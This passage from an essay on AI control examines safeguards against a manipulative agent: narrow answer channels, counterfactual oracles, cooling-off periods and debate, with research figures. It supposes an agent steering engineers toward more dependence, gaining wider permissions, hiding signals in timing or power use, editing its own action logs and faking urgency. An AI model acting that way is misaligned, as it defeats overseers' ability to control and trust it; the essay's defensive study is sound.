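The agent could gradually steer the company through a series of answers that are each defensible. Each time it chooses which service to replace, it might favour the option that leaves the company slightly more dependent on the agent. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concedes that a narrow channel doesn't prevent this kind of steering.

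A longer list of options gives the AI more influence over the outcome. *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, describes using one to choose which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The oracle names one team, people choose another at random, and the oracle earns its reward if they judge after a year that its team did better. This is a clever way to get advice on a hard question, but a choice among a million options carries about 20 bits of information. If one of those projects would cause a catastrophe while looking excellent for its first year, a hostile oracle could pick it.

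### Safe answers that are dangerous together

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but want an answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe answers, but there are 1,024 ways to combine their choices, and nobody has checked that all the combinations are safe.

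The server company could make this mistake with much shorter lists. Suppose the engineers ask the AI which component is causing the trouble, and then what to do with that component. The AI could answer "the backup service" and then "switch it off." Each answer is harmless on its own, because each is sometimes correct. But by giving both, the AI has told the engineers to switch off the backups.

Two oracles could produce such a pair without communicating. Each can work out what the other is likely to say, and both gain if the combined message gets them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to handle the answers one at a time. People check the first 5 bits, reward the first oracle and shut it down, and only then start the second. An oracle that has already received its reward gains nothing from what happens next. The remedy fails if nobody can check the first half without the second,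 so this design works best for questions that break into parts people can verify one at a time.

A limit on the size of each answer therefore has to come with a limit on the number of questions. If the engineers ask one yes-or-no question every working day, after about a month they will have received one of 2^20 possible sequences of answers. Under the invented figure, the total risk across those sequences is 65%, compared with at most 0.004% for the 40 possible answers considered individually (a yes and a no for each of 20 questions).

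The second number is probably too pessimistic for answers spread over a month. People forget earlier answers, so a thousand bits must be more dangerous in a minute than over a year. But the engineers may keep all the answers in one document, which undoes much of the benefit of spreading them out. They could also widen the channel on purpose, for example by asking an oracle that only answers yes or no whether the first bit of a useful program is a 1, then asking about the second bit, and so on until they have all 8,000 bits.

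Repeated questions also change how the engineers treat the answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, represents an adviser's influence by a number ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next according to

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε(t) + η (1 − ε(t)),

where η is how much a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, a hundred reliance-building messages take a person from ignoring the adviser to following it 63% of the time. A check on each single message would never raise an alarm, because no message has more influence than the person's current reliance gives it.

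In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser that seeks approval gains nothing by building reliance if the relationship restarts every 15 rounds, but does gain if it lasts 16. This threshold doesn't carry over directly to a narrow channel, because it comes from numbers chosen for illustration and because Oberman's general results on lost control assume that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, which a short list of allowed answers rules out. However, an agent can still earn trust by giving accurate yes-or-no answers, just as it can by writing essays.

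*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists another precaution against slow manipulation, resetting the oracle after every question. This stops the oracle from carrying a plan from one answer to the next, but the engineers remain as reliant on it as before, whereas the "reset" in Oberman's model restores the person's independence. The company might also have to rotate its engineers.

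### Timing and other side channels

An answer can carry information in ways that are not on the list. If the agent can choose which second of a minute to reply in, a yes-or-no answer has 120 distinguishable forms and can carry almost 7 bits instead of one. Three such answers allow more than 1.7 million sequences, which is more than the 20-bit row of the table.

Delay is the most obvious of these side channels. The agent might also vary how much electricity or computing time it uses, which would show up on a bill. It might trigger error messages or refuse to answer only some questions. Even the tools that researchers use to inspect an AI's internal workings can become a channel if the agent can influence what the tools display.

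Some of these side channels are easy to close. A separate program can hold every answer and release it at noon, and the company can count silence and "undetermined" as answers when it adds up the bits. But nobody can be sure of having found every side channel in a complicated system. This is less worrying if the engineers see only the released answer, because a signal can't persuade people it never reaches. They should keep the billing data and internal logs away from whoever makes the decision.

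### Removing the motive instead

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, lets the AI say as much as it likes but pays it only when nobody is listening. The server company could use it to forecast next week's outages:

1. The agent writes down a forecast, o, of the number of outages, F.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E.
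3. If erasure happens, nobody ever reads the forecast. A program counts the outages and gives the agent a score, S(F, o).
4. If it doesn't, the system shuts the agent down with a reward of zero, and then the engineers read the forecast.

The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the agent's forecast, and o is the actual outcome. S has to be a proper scoring rule, so the agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it really expects. A common one is −(F − o)². If the agent forecasts four outages and there are six, it scores −4.

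The agent can earn a reward only if nobody reads its forecast. If the engineers do read it, the reward is already fixed at zero, so the agent gains nothing by misleading them. Its best policy is therefore to give the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast.

The erasure has to be truly random, because an agent that could influence the draw would have an incentive to get its forecast read. Under this scoring rule, a forecast that people read always scores zero, while an erased one can never score above zero.

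The two designs fail in different circumstances. A counterfactual oracle can send a persuasive 10,000-word argument, and only its lack of any aim to influence the reader protects them. If training has left it with an aim outside the current episode, such as helping later copies of itself, the procedure does not stop it from pursuing that aim through its answers. The low-bandwidth oracle's limit of a single low-bandwidth answer holds whatever the AI's aims are, which is a strong reason for an overseer who doubts the AI's motives to prefer it. The counterfactual design also needs a scoring program that the AI cannot corrupt, and nobody watches the episodes in which it might try to corrupt it.

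It also learns slowly, since it learns only from the erased episodes. If the company erases 1% of forecasts, the AI needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 episodes it can learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a variant in which erasure happens only inside the model of the world that the AI uses for planning, so the engineers can read every answer. But the AI has to predict how people behave when they face a blank screen, and its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have been as uninformative as a blank screen.

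### Which questions each design can answer

The counterfactual oracle suits questions about quantities that a program can measure later. It can answer many of them at once, because the scores for separate forecasts add up. It cannot predict whether a repair would work unless someone commits to trying that repair whenever the oracle's answer is erased. People must also not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expected this, it would predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

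Free text is riskier. One entrant in *Contest* suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message people would want to send back to themselves from a week in the future. The entrant then pointed out that if a dangerous AI came to power during that week, it could write the message, and the oracle would deliver it to people in the present. The oracle would not be trying to manipulate anyone, but its readers would still be exposed to manipulation. A milder version of this problem can arise with a low-bandwidth oracle. If one of the permitted answers would stop such an AI from seizing control of the reward and setting it to the maximum, the oracle gets more reward by recommending something else.

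The low-bandwidth oracle suits questions where it chooses from a list and people can judge the choice afterwards, even if only subjectively. It works poorly when its answer changes the outcome, because people always read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors panic, the company goes bankrupt, and the system receives the maximum score for accuracy.

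Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. Asking which of five disks has the most faulty sectors meets this condition, but asking which of five start-ups will raise the most money doesn't if investors hear the answer, because it could influence where they invest.

They also ran a small experiment on this problem, training a simple neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when they were published.

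This was the intended result, since the oracle was forecasting a world without its own forecast. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts could predict 10.5 for that company under the same formula, and the company would then earn exactly 10.5. The announcement alone would have raised the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle is wrong about the real world, but people know in which way.

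Holtman points out that overseers want warnings that help them prevent the predicted event. If the server agent is rewarded for accuracy and predicts that the payment system will fail on Friday, it gets a lower reward when the engineers use the warning to fix the system on Thursday. Next time it may predict a failure that they cannot prevent. A counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because it predicts what would happen if nobody heard the warning. But nobody hears the warning when an erasure occurs. With erasures 1% of the time, the company would lose one warning in a hundred and have to let those failures happen, so it should not rely on this oracle alone.

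### Restatement by a weaker model

Another way to narrow the channel is to put a second AI between the agent and the engineers. The agent can write anything, and a weaker model, which the company has more reason to trust, restates it. The engineers read only the restatement. This removes the original wording, so any trick that depends on a particular string of symbols fails.

Whether it counts as a procedural safeguard depends on what the weaker model may write. Suppose it can only choose from a fixed list. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, to AI agents. Under this theorem, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If a program maps whatever the AI writes to one of D permitted outputs, or to a single extra output when nothing matches, at most log2(D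 + 1) bits get through, which is 5 bits for 31 permitted outputs. This limit holds even if the weaker model chooses badly.

If the weaker model writes free text, this cap is far too high to be useful, because even a weak model can produce an enormous number of different paragraphs. The weaker model also has to decide what the agent's main point is and which details to drop, so it acts as a kind of filter and can be exploited like one. A strong agent might mislead it, or predict how it will rephrase a message and write the original accordingly.

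A faithful paraphrase probably does little to reduce ordinary persuasion, because it keeps the factual claims, which seem to account for most of the persuasive effect. A paraphrase that drops most of those claims may help a good deal, but a word limit could have given the company much of the same benefit. Free restatement is mainly useful against a persuader that sends a single message and relies on its exact wording.

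### The missing reasons

The biggest drawback of a narrow channel is that the engineers cannot see why the AI chose its answer. If they ban argument and ask only "Is this safe?", a hostile agent answers yes every time. If the engineers trust it, they approve all 10 harmful requests in the invented example, one more than the agent gets approved by arguing. If they don't, its answers are useless. Sarma and Hay warn that an oracle could use hard-to-verify answers to carry out complicated plans without its users' knowledge.

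A narrow answer is much more useful when people can use it to decide where to look. Choosing one log file out of 1,024 takes 10 bits and might save the engineers a week of searching. They can open the file and see whether the fault is there, without trusting the agent. An agent that lies can waste an afternoon or steer them away from the right file, but it cannot make a healthy disk look broken. A machine can check some outputs, such as formal proofs.

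*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends testing a random selection of the answers that take a long time to check, and choosing which ones to test only after the oracle has answered. If the engineers test 1,000 answers and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3% are wrong. Random testing works well against an agent that is often wrong, but it would probably miss a single lie saved for the question that matters most. If the agent tells one lie in 10,000 answers and the engineers test 1,000, they have only a 10% chance of finding it, so they should check the most important answers every time.

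An agent that can only answer questions also cannot report a problem nobody asks about. If the backups have been failing for six weeks and nobody asks about them, nobody finds out. The company could ask the agent every morning whether it has anything to report and permit five answers: nothing to report, disks, network, backups or access. This would catch the failure on the first day, and each answer carries little more than two bits. But by the ninth morning there are almost two million possible sequences of answers. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one harmful sequence exists is 86%.

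Few companies would switch off a useful alarm because of that number, and they would be right to keep it on. The assumption is invented, and nobody has reason to believe that nine one-word alarms can unhinge an engineer who checks each of them. A strict lifetime limit on bits makes sense for a system that might be a single-message persuader, and people would have to save such a system for a handful of very valuable questions. Against weaker persuaders, the short list helps mainly by keeping the agent's arguments away from the engineers, and the company can reasonably ask every morning.

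## Delays and cooling-off periods

The server company could also make its engineers wait before they decide. If the agent asks for wider permissions on Monday, a three-day rule would stop anyone from approving the request before Thursday. The agent's influence might fade in the meantime. The engineers might also think of objections that didn't occur to them during the conversation, and they could check the agent's claims against other sources.

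A night's sleep may be enough to relieve the pressure on an overseer, and checking a claim takes as long as the claim requires, but the influence of an agent's arguments may take months to fade. An engineer who forgets what the agent told her loses the sound arguments along with the misleading ones, so fading on its own is little better than refusing some requests at random. Checking is more likely to favour the sound arguments.

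### How much fades in three days

Suppose the AI's effect in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points over about ten months, shrank at a constant rate. After t months it would be

12.9 × e^(−kt), where k = ln(12.9 / 1.9) / 10 ≈ 0.19.

The half-life, ln(2) / k, is then about 3.6 months, so a three-day wait would reduce the effect by only about 2%, from 12.9 points to 12.7.

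The estimate is rough, partly because ten months is only the median gap and some participants answered after five. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which gives half-lives between about two and five months. Even with the shortest half-life in that range, a three-day wait removes only about 3% of the effect.

The one-month follow-up to the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests faster fading.

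| Follow-up | Share of effect remaining | Half-life at a constant rate | Removed by a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 experiments, after about ten months | 14% | 3.6 months | 2% |
| 2025 experiments, after one month | 36–42% | 21–24 days | 8–10% |

In the invented example, the agent's arguments add 7 harmful approvals per 100 requests. Removing 2% of that influence would prevent about one harmful approval in every 700 requests, and removing 10% would prevent about one in every 140. Few companies would delay every request by three days to get either reduction.

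These data can't test the assumption that the effect fades at a constant rate, because each set of experiments measured it only twice, right after the conversation and once later. The effect might lose most of its strength overnight and then hardly change, or it might last for months and then drop sharply. A curve that drops steeply and then flattens can even fit both follow-ups. For example, if the share remaining after t months is (1 + t/0.14)^(−0.45), then 39% remains after one month and 15% after ten, but 21% disappears in the first three days.

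That curve connects results from experiments with different models and participants, so there is no particular reason to believe it. Measuring the effect of a three-day wait would require asking participants again after three days.

It also isn't safe to assume that an AI's influence fades faster than a person's. In a follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. The researchers had thought the AI's effect might fade faster, because long, rapid messages leave readers less opportunity to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last. The follow-up was not preregistered, and the human figure is too uncertain to give the gap much weight.

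Besides, the engineers will probably open the request again on Thursday and read the same arguments a second time.

### Influence that lasts

An older experiment gives another reason not to rely on the effects of persuasion fading. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence was not compelling enough or did not address each believer's own reasons. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

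In Costello and colleagues' first study, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%. Participants were asked again after ten days and after two months, and the effect was still there at two months. With a half-life of three weeks, only about 15% of the effect would have remained by then. The slower rate from the 2026 follow-up would have left about two thirds, which fits their result better.

*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and report that the direction, statistical significance and approximate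 size of the results are unchanged. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The main finding therefore looks fairly solid.

It is unclear why this effect lasted better than the effects on policy opinions. The model was arguing for the truth, and true beliefs may get more support from what people read afterwards. Alternatively, arguments that answer a person's own reasons may have longer-lasting effects. In that case, a cooling-off period would protect the server company less, because its agent knows its engineers well.

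A delay could even make some arguments more persuasive, through what psychologists call the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a paper on fake-news warnings, describes the effect in someone who reads a persuasive message and then learns of a reason to distrust it. Over time, the person stops connecting the message with that reason, and the message becomes persuasive again. On Monday, an engineer may discount the claim that night outages last longer because it comes from the agent that is arguing for night work, but by Thursday she may remember the claim and forget why she doubted it.

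*The continued influence effect and situation models* cites Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis of the sleeper effect to support the idea that the link between a claim and its source's credibility weakens over time. In the paper's own experiment, participants did unrelated tasks for 45 minutes, which the researchers expected to be long enough for the immediate effect of the source's credibility to disappear. If distrust can fade that quickly, people could remember an argument long after they stop distrusting its source.

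Suppose an argument would shift an engineer's opinion by 10 points, but her distrust of the agent reduces the shift to 4. A month later, the argument retains 39% of its original 10-point effect, but she has forgotten where she heard it, so her distrust no longer reduces that effect. The argument now shifts her opinion by 3.9 points, almost as much as it did before the delay.

It is hard to say how often this happens. *The Trajectory of Truth* discusses a related finding, that people tend to believe statements they have seen before. The effect should grow with time if it happens because people forget the source, and shrink if it happens because a recently seen statement feels familiar. Either way, the company can protect itself with little effort by printing the source beside each claim in the file the engineers read on Thursday. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found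 that simple reminders made the effects of corrections last considerably longer.

Warnings given in advance wear off too. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* cites earlier work in which such a warning was not significantly weaker after a week, although some researchers think the weakening becomes detectable after two. A three-day wait falls well within that time. A wait long enough for the agent's arguments to lose their effect might also be long enough for the engineers' training in resisting them to wear off.

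### Waiting first or reversing later

The company could instead let engineers approve the request at once and give them three days to change their minds. Both rules allow three days for second thoughts, but they have different defaults. If the engineers do nothing, the agent keeps its permissions under this rule but doesn't get them under a waiting period.

Consumer law has let buyers reverse some purchases for decades. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, requires door-to-door sellers to tell buyers that they can cancel most purchases of more than $25 within three business days. European Union law also gives consumers a right to withdraw from some contracts. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes the worries that led to the American rules. Salesmen wore people down in their own homes, where good manners made it awkward to end the conversation, and could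 claim that the discount would be gone if they had to come back.

In 1968, the US House of Representatives agreed without debate to a congressman's proposal that lenders taking a claim on a borrower's home should disclose the terms three days before the deal. In negotiations with the Senate, this waiting period became a right to cancel within three days after the deal. The official report gives no reason for the change.

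Buyers seem to rarely use cooling-off periods to cancel purchases. In 2010, Sovern's assistants surveyed businesses that had to offer a right to cancel, most of them home-improvement contractors. Of those that gave customers the required notice, 35% reported that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, many had bought something covered by a cooling-off rule, but none reported using it to cancel.

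A right to cancel may be useful even if buyers rarely use it. One senator argued in 1971 that salesmen would give up high-pressure tactics if buyers could cancel after thinking it over. If so, few buyers would need to cancel. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern accepted that sellers might be offering better deals, or that the right might not be doing any good. His survey gives more support to the second explanation, because cancellations this rare would hardly deter a dishonest seller. But only about 11% of the businesses he approached answered, and the ones that refused may have been the ones with angry customers.

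There are several plausible reasons why buyers don't cancel:

- Many have learned nothing new. In the 1981 survey, about 82% of buyers received the goods only after the three days had passed. Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer, for *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014), that people often don't realise they want out until it is too late.
- Some don't notice the right. Of the sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% reported that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers in person.
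- People tend to value what they already have and to defend choices they have already made. Some of the dissatisfied buyers in 1981 also did not want to offend the salesperson.

Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports Australian research in which customers with a cooling-off period stuck with their choice even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

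Unlike these buyers, engineers know the rule exists, have the job of applying it, and can look at the servers before deciding. But they may be just as reluctant to reverse an approval they have signed and defended to colleagues. If they reversed only 2% of their approvals, as in the better part of Sovern's survey, the nine harmful approvals in the invented example would still almost always stand.

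Reversing a decision is also less reliable when the decision gave away control. A customer who cancels the purchase of a vacuum cleaner can send it back, but the server agent could use its new permissions on the first night to change the software that records its actions. The engineers who review the approval on Thursday would then be reading a record the agent could have edited. Being able to withdraw permissions is still useful, but it cannot replace a waiting period before granting them.

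### Evidence from firearm waiting periods

A waiting period for buying a gun delays when the buyer receives it. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes two purposes of these laws in American states: to let a suicidal or violent impulse pass, and to give the police time to find out whether the buyer is acting for someone who is barred from owning a gun.

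Waiting-period laws for guns probably save some lives, but how many is uncertain. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* cites an estimate by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 7–11%, or 22 to 35 deaths a year in the average state. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates a smaller reduction in firearm suicides of 2%, with a 95% interval from a 9% fall to a 6% rise and a 71% probability that there is any reduction. Its estimate of the effect on homicides is close to zero. A literature review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* calls the evidence on firearm suicides "moderate".

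This evidence supports the idea that a delay of a few days can stop someone from acting on a decision made in a bad moment. Some of the research in *Trends and Disparities* found that waits of two to seven days were the most effective. An engineer who would approve a request while tired and handling an outage at three in the morning may well refuse it two days later.

The comparison with waiting periods for guns is much weaker when the agent has calmly convinced an engineer. She isn't acting on impulse, so she will probably hold the same view after the delay unless she learns something new in the meantime. The gun laws also address a state of mind that the buyer already has, whereas the agent can choose when to send its request and can influence the engineer for months beforehand.

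### Rules for the waiting period

If fading does little and relief from pressure helps mainly with hasty decisions, the value of a delay depends on what happens during it, and a badly designed one could make things worse. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI doesn't tire of a conversation and can contact people as often as is most persuasive. If the server agent normally sends an engineer six messages a day, a three-day wait with no limit on messages would give it 18 more chances to argue.

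So the agent must have no contact with the people deciding. The company could count the three days from the agent's last message to them on any subject, including an incident summary that happens to mention how long the latest night outage lasted. Someone still has to run the servers, so with three engineers, one could work with the agent that week while the other two decide. The engineer on duty should not pass on the agent's views to them, because an argument may be more persuasive coming from a trusted colleague than from the agent.

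The engineers should ask the agent their questions before the waiting period starts. If they think of another question during it, they can ask, but the answer restarts the waiting period. This should be inconvenient, because otherwise the agent could put something puzzling in its request so that the engineers come back to ask about it.

The company also has to make sure that the agent cannot edit the time stamps that show when the wait began. A British committee that considered cooling-off periods in 1962 similarly worried that a dishonest salesman might lie about the order of events.

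If the three days end without a decision, the request should lapse. Federal background checks on American gun buyers work the other way. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that if a check is unfinished after three business days, the sale goes ahead by default. The cases that are hardest to check are therefore the most likely to get through unchecked. Under a similar rule, an AI agent that wanted approval could make its request slow to verify.

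Refusal can be an unsafe default. If the agent asks to shut down a service that is leaking customer data, doing nothing for three days may be the worst choice available. The company should decide in advance which state is safe for each kind of decision. For new permissions, the safe state is nearly always that the agent does not have them.

### Claimed urgency

An AI agent can object to a waiting period by claiming there is no time. It might warn that the payment system will fail tonight unless it gets its permissions now. This could be true, so a rule that ignored every such warning would eventually do serious damage. But exempting every request the agent calls urgent would make the rule worthless, because the agent would call everything urgent.

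The FTC's rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) sensibly lets a buyer waive the right to cancel only if the buyer made the first contact and needs the goods for a genuine and immediate personal emergency. The buyer must also handwrite, date and sign a separate statement that describes the emergency and expressly waives the right. This makes it harder for a seller to invent an emergency and hide the waiver in the small print. It isn't foolproof, since one business in Sovern's survey told customers they could waive the right and have the work start immediately.

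The server company could require that only an engineer, not the agent, declare an emergency. The engineer would have to find the problem on an instrument the agent does not control, and write down what the problem is and why it can't wait. If the agent can still talk engineers into signing such statements, the company will need additional safeguards.

Even a real emergency rarely justifies everything an agent requests. If the payment system is about to fail and the agent asks for standing permission to make repairs at any hour, an engineer can apply the one repair that prevents the failure, as engineers have done with the previous two hundred repairs. The request for standing permission can still wait. The agent may send its warning at once, because the delay applies only to granting permissions.

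Delaying an AI agent's request for a new permission usually does little harm. If the permission would prevent an hour of outages a week, a three-day delay means about 26 more minutes of outages. When an agent insists that such a request can't wait three days, that is a reason to examine the request more closely.

### Checking the request

The company should name who will check the AI's claims and which claims they will check. Otherwise everyone may wait out the delay and then vote as they would have without it. The length of the delay should depend on how long the checking takes. If collecting the records takes five days, a three-day delay ends before the overseers have them.

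Suppose the check exposes five of the nine harmful requests that the engineers would have approved, and leads them to reject three of the 81 sound ones by mistake. They would then approve 78 sound requests and 4 harmful ones, reducing the harmful share of approvals from 10% to about 5%. These figures are invented, and a check will do much worse if the agent's claims are about the distant future or if all the relevant evidence comes from the agent. But even a check half as good would prevent far more harm than waiting three days for the engineers to forget what the agent said.

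For the permissions request, one engineer could use monitoring data that the agent can't alter to compare how long outages last at night and during the day. She could also read a random 20 of the 200 accepted proposals. If 40 of the 200 were substantial repairs, a sample of that size would miss all of them only about 1% of the time. She should also list everything that the new permissions would allow, which requires no data.

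She might find that night outages do last longer, that all 20 proposals in the sample were routine restarts, and that the request covers the recording software even though no outage involved it. The engineers could then let the agent restart services at night for 30 days and refuse the rest of the request. The permission would expire after the 30 days unless they renewed it.

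## Structured arguments: debate, fixed formats and checkable claims

A fixed format can help engineers check an agent's claims faster. The format sets who speaks, in what order and at what length, and what must support each claim. The server company can enforce it without deciding whether any argument is good. Formats range in strictness from a template that the agent fills in to a proof that a computer checks line by line. Debate, in which a second AI argues against the first, is somewhere in between.

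Length limits probably don't favour true claims over false ones, since accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A good format would make false claims harder to defend than true ones.

### Templates and checked quotations

A template could require the agent to state each claim in one sentence, name the record that supports it and describe what an engineer would see in that record if the claim were false. Software would return any request with an empty field. In the request for wider permissions, the agent would cite the outage log for its claim that night outages last longer. It would probably have no record an engineer could check for its claim that the new permissions are safe, and that gap is much easier to see in a form than in a well-written page.

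The agent still chooses which claims to make, though, and it can fill every field with true statements that miss the point. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar format while training a language model on maths problems. The model learned from the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, which decided whether each answer was right. It had to write its solutions in short numbered steps, but it still learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics. A template may work better for engineers who use it to look things up, but numbered steps alone don't seem to keep a judge from being fooled.

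A stricter rule requires the agent to support its claims with exact quotations, which software compares with the original records. Researchers have used this rule in experiments with short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes debaters who have read the story and a judge who hasn't. The debaters can use certified quotations, so the judge knows that the quoted words are in the story but may not know whether a debater has interpreted them correctly.

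Checking quotations stops AI systems from swaying a judge with made-up ones, a crude trick that they do use. In one experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an AI critic routinely made up quotations and easily swayed a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened.

Selective quotation is harder to stop. The agent could quote "backup completed" from a log whose next line records that the copy was unreadable. An engineer who sees only the quotation won't know this, but a second AI with access to the same log could quote the next line.

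### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a simple game:

1. A person puts a question to two AI systems.
2. Each system states its answer.
3. The two take turns making statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system wins.

The judge needs instructions, such as picking whichever system said the most useful true thing. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the original debate proposal also had judges vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie.

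Suppose the engineers ask whether the server agent should get its wider permissions. The agent argues that it should, because night outages last longer. The critic concedes that they do, but points out that the request also covers the software that records the agent's actions, and that no outage in the log involved that software. The agent can answer this only by naming an outage that did, which an engineer can look up in a minute. She doesn't have to weigh the whole case, because the two systems have narrowed their disagreement to one point.

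This addresses omissions, which templates and most filters fail to catch. The critic gains by pointing out whatever the agent left out, so the engineers don't have to guess what is missing.

The proposal depends on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that tells the truth. Irving and colleagues hoped that, in any Nash equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy), both systems would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They treated the premise as something to test in each setting.

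They also intended debate to train AI systems, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. The engineers would use it for a single decision, which is how most experiments with human judges have tested it. Kenton and colleagues recount that in early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer hard questions about a story. Longer debates that included quotations and let the judge ask questions did help when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

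### Debate compared with a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They make the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time. An engineer who hears only from the server agent is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on factual claims about COVID-19. The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Each session had three rounds and took about 11 minutes. The judges gave an answer and a confidence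 rating before and after each session. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each format.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Most of that difference came from judges with mainstream beliefs. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

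Debate did best at protecting people who started with the right answer. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, but only 8.6% of debates. Among sessions they started with the right answer, the rates were about 36% for consultancy and 13% for debate.

The judges were also poor at distinguishing a truthful consultant from a misleading one. They ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions in which it argued for the right answer and in 63% of those in which it argued for the wrong one. In the debates, they sided with the truthful system 70% of the time and with the misleading one 30%.

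If engineers responded in the same way to the agent's 90 sound and 10 harmful requests, they would approve about 76 sound requests and 6 harmful ones under consultancy, and about 63 and 3 under debate. The harmful share of approvals would fall from just under 8% to under 5%, and the company would lose a dozen or so sound requests. A procedural safeguard should produce this pattern, but the comparison is loose. It assumes that debate works equally well for true and false claims, and engineers who knew that most requests were sound would approve more of them.

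The consultants also left judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates but 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always claiming to be 50% sure.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger debaters than earlier experiments and found a smaller benefit than its headline suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, with three turns of up to 100 words for each debater. The five human experiments had 507 participants and also tested panels of judges. Single judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not change significantly after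 consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

The debate group started below 50% accuracy on a question with two possible answers, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Random guessing after the debate would have raised their accuracy to 50%. An accuracy of 57.6% is better than guessing, but a company probably wouldn't want to rely on it for an important permission. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more likely to be right, so the engineers could treat a hesitant verdict as a refusal until someone has checked the facts.

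### Who speaks last

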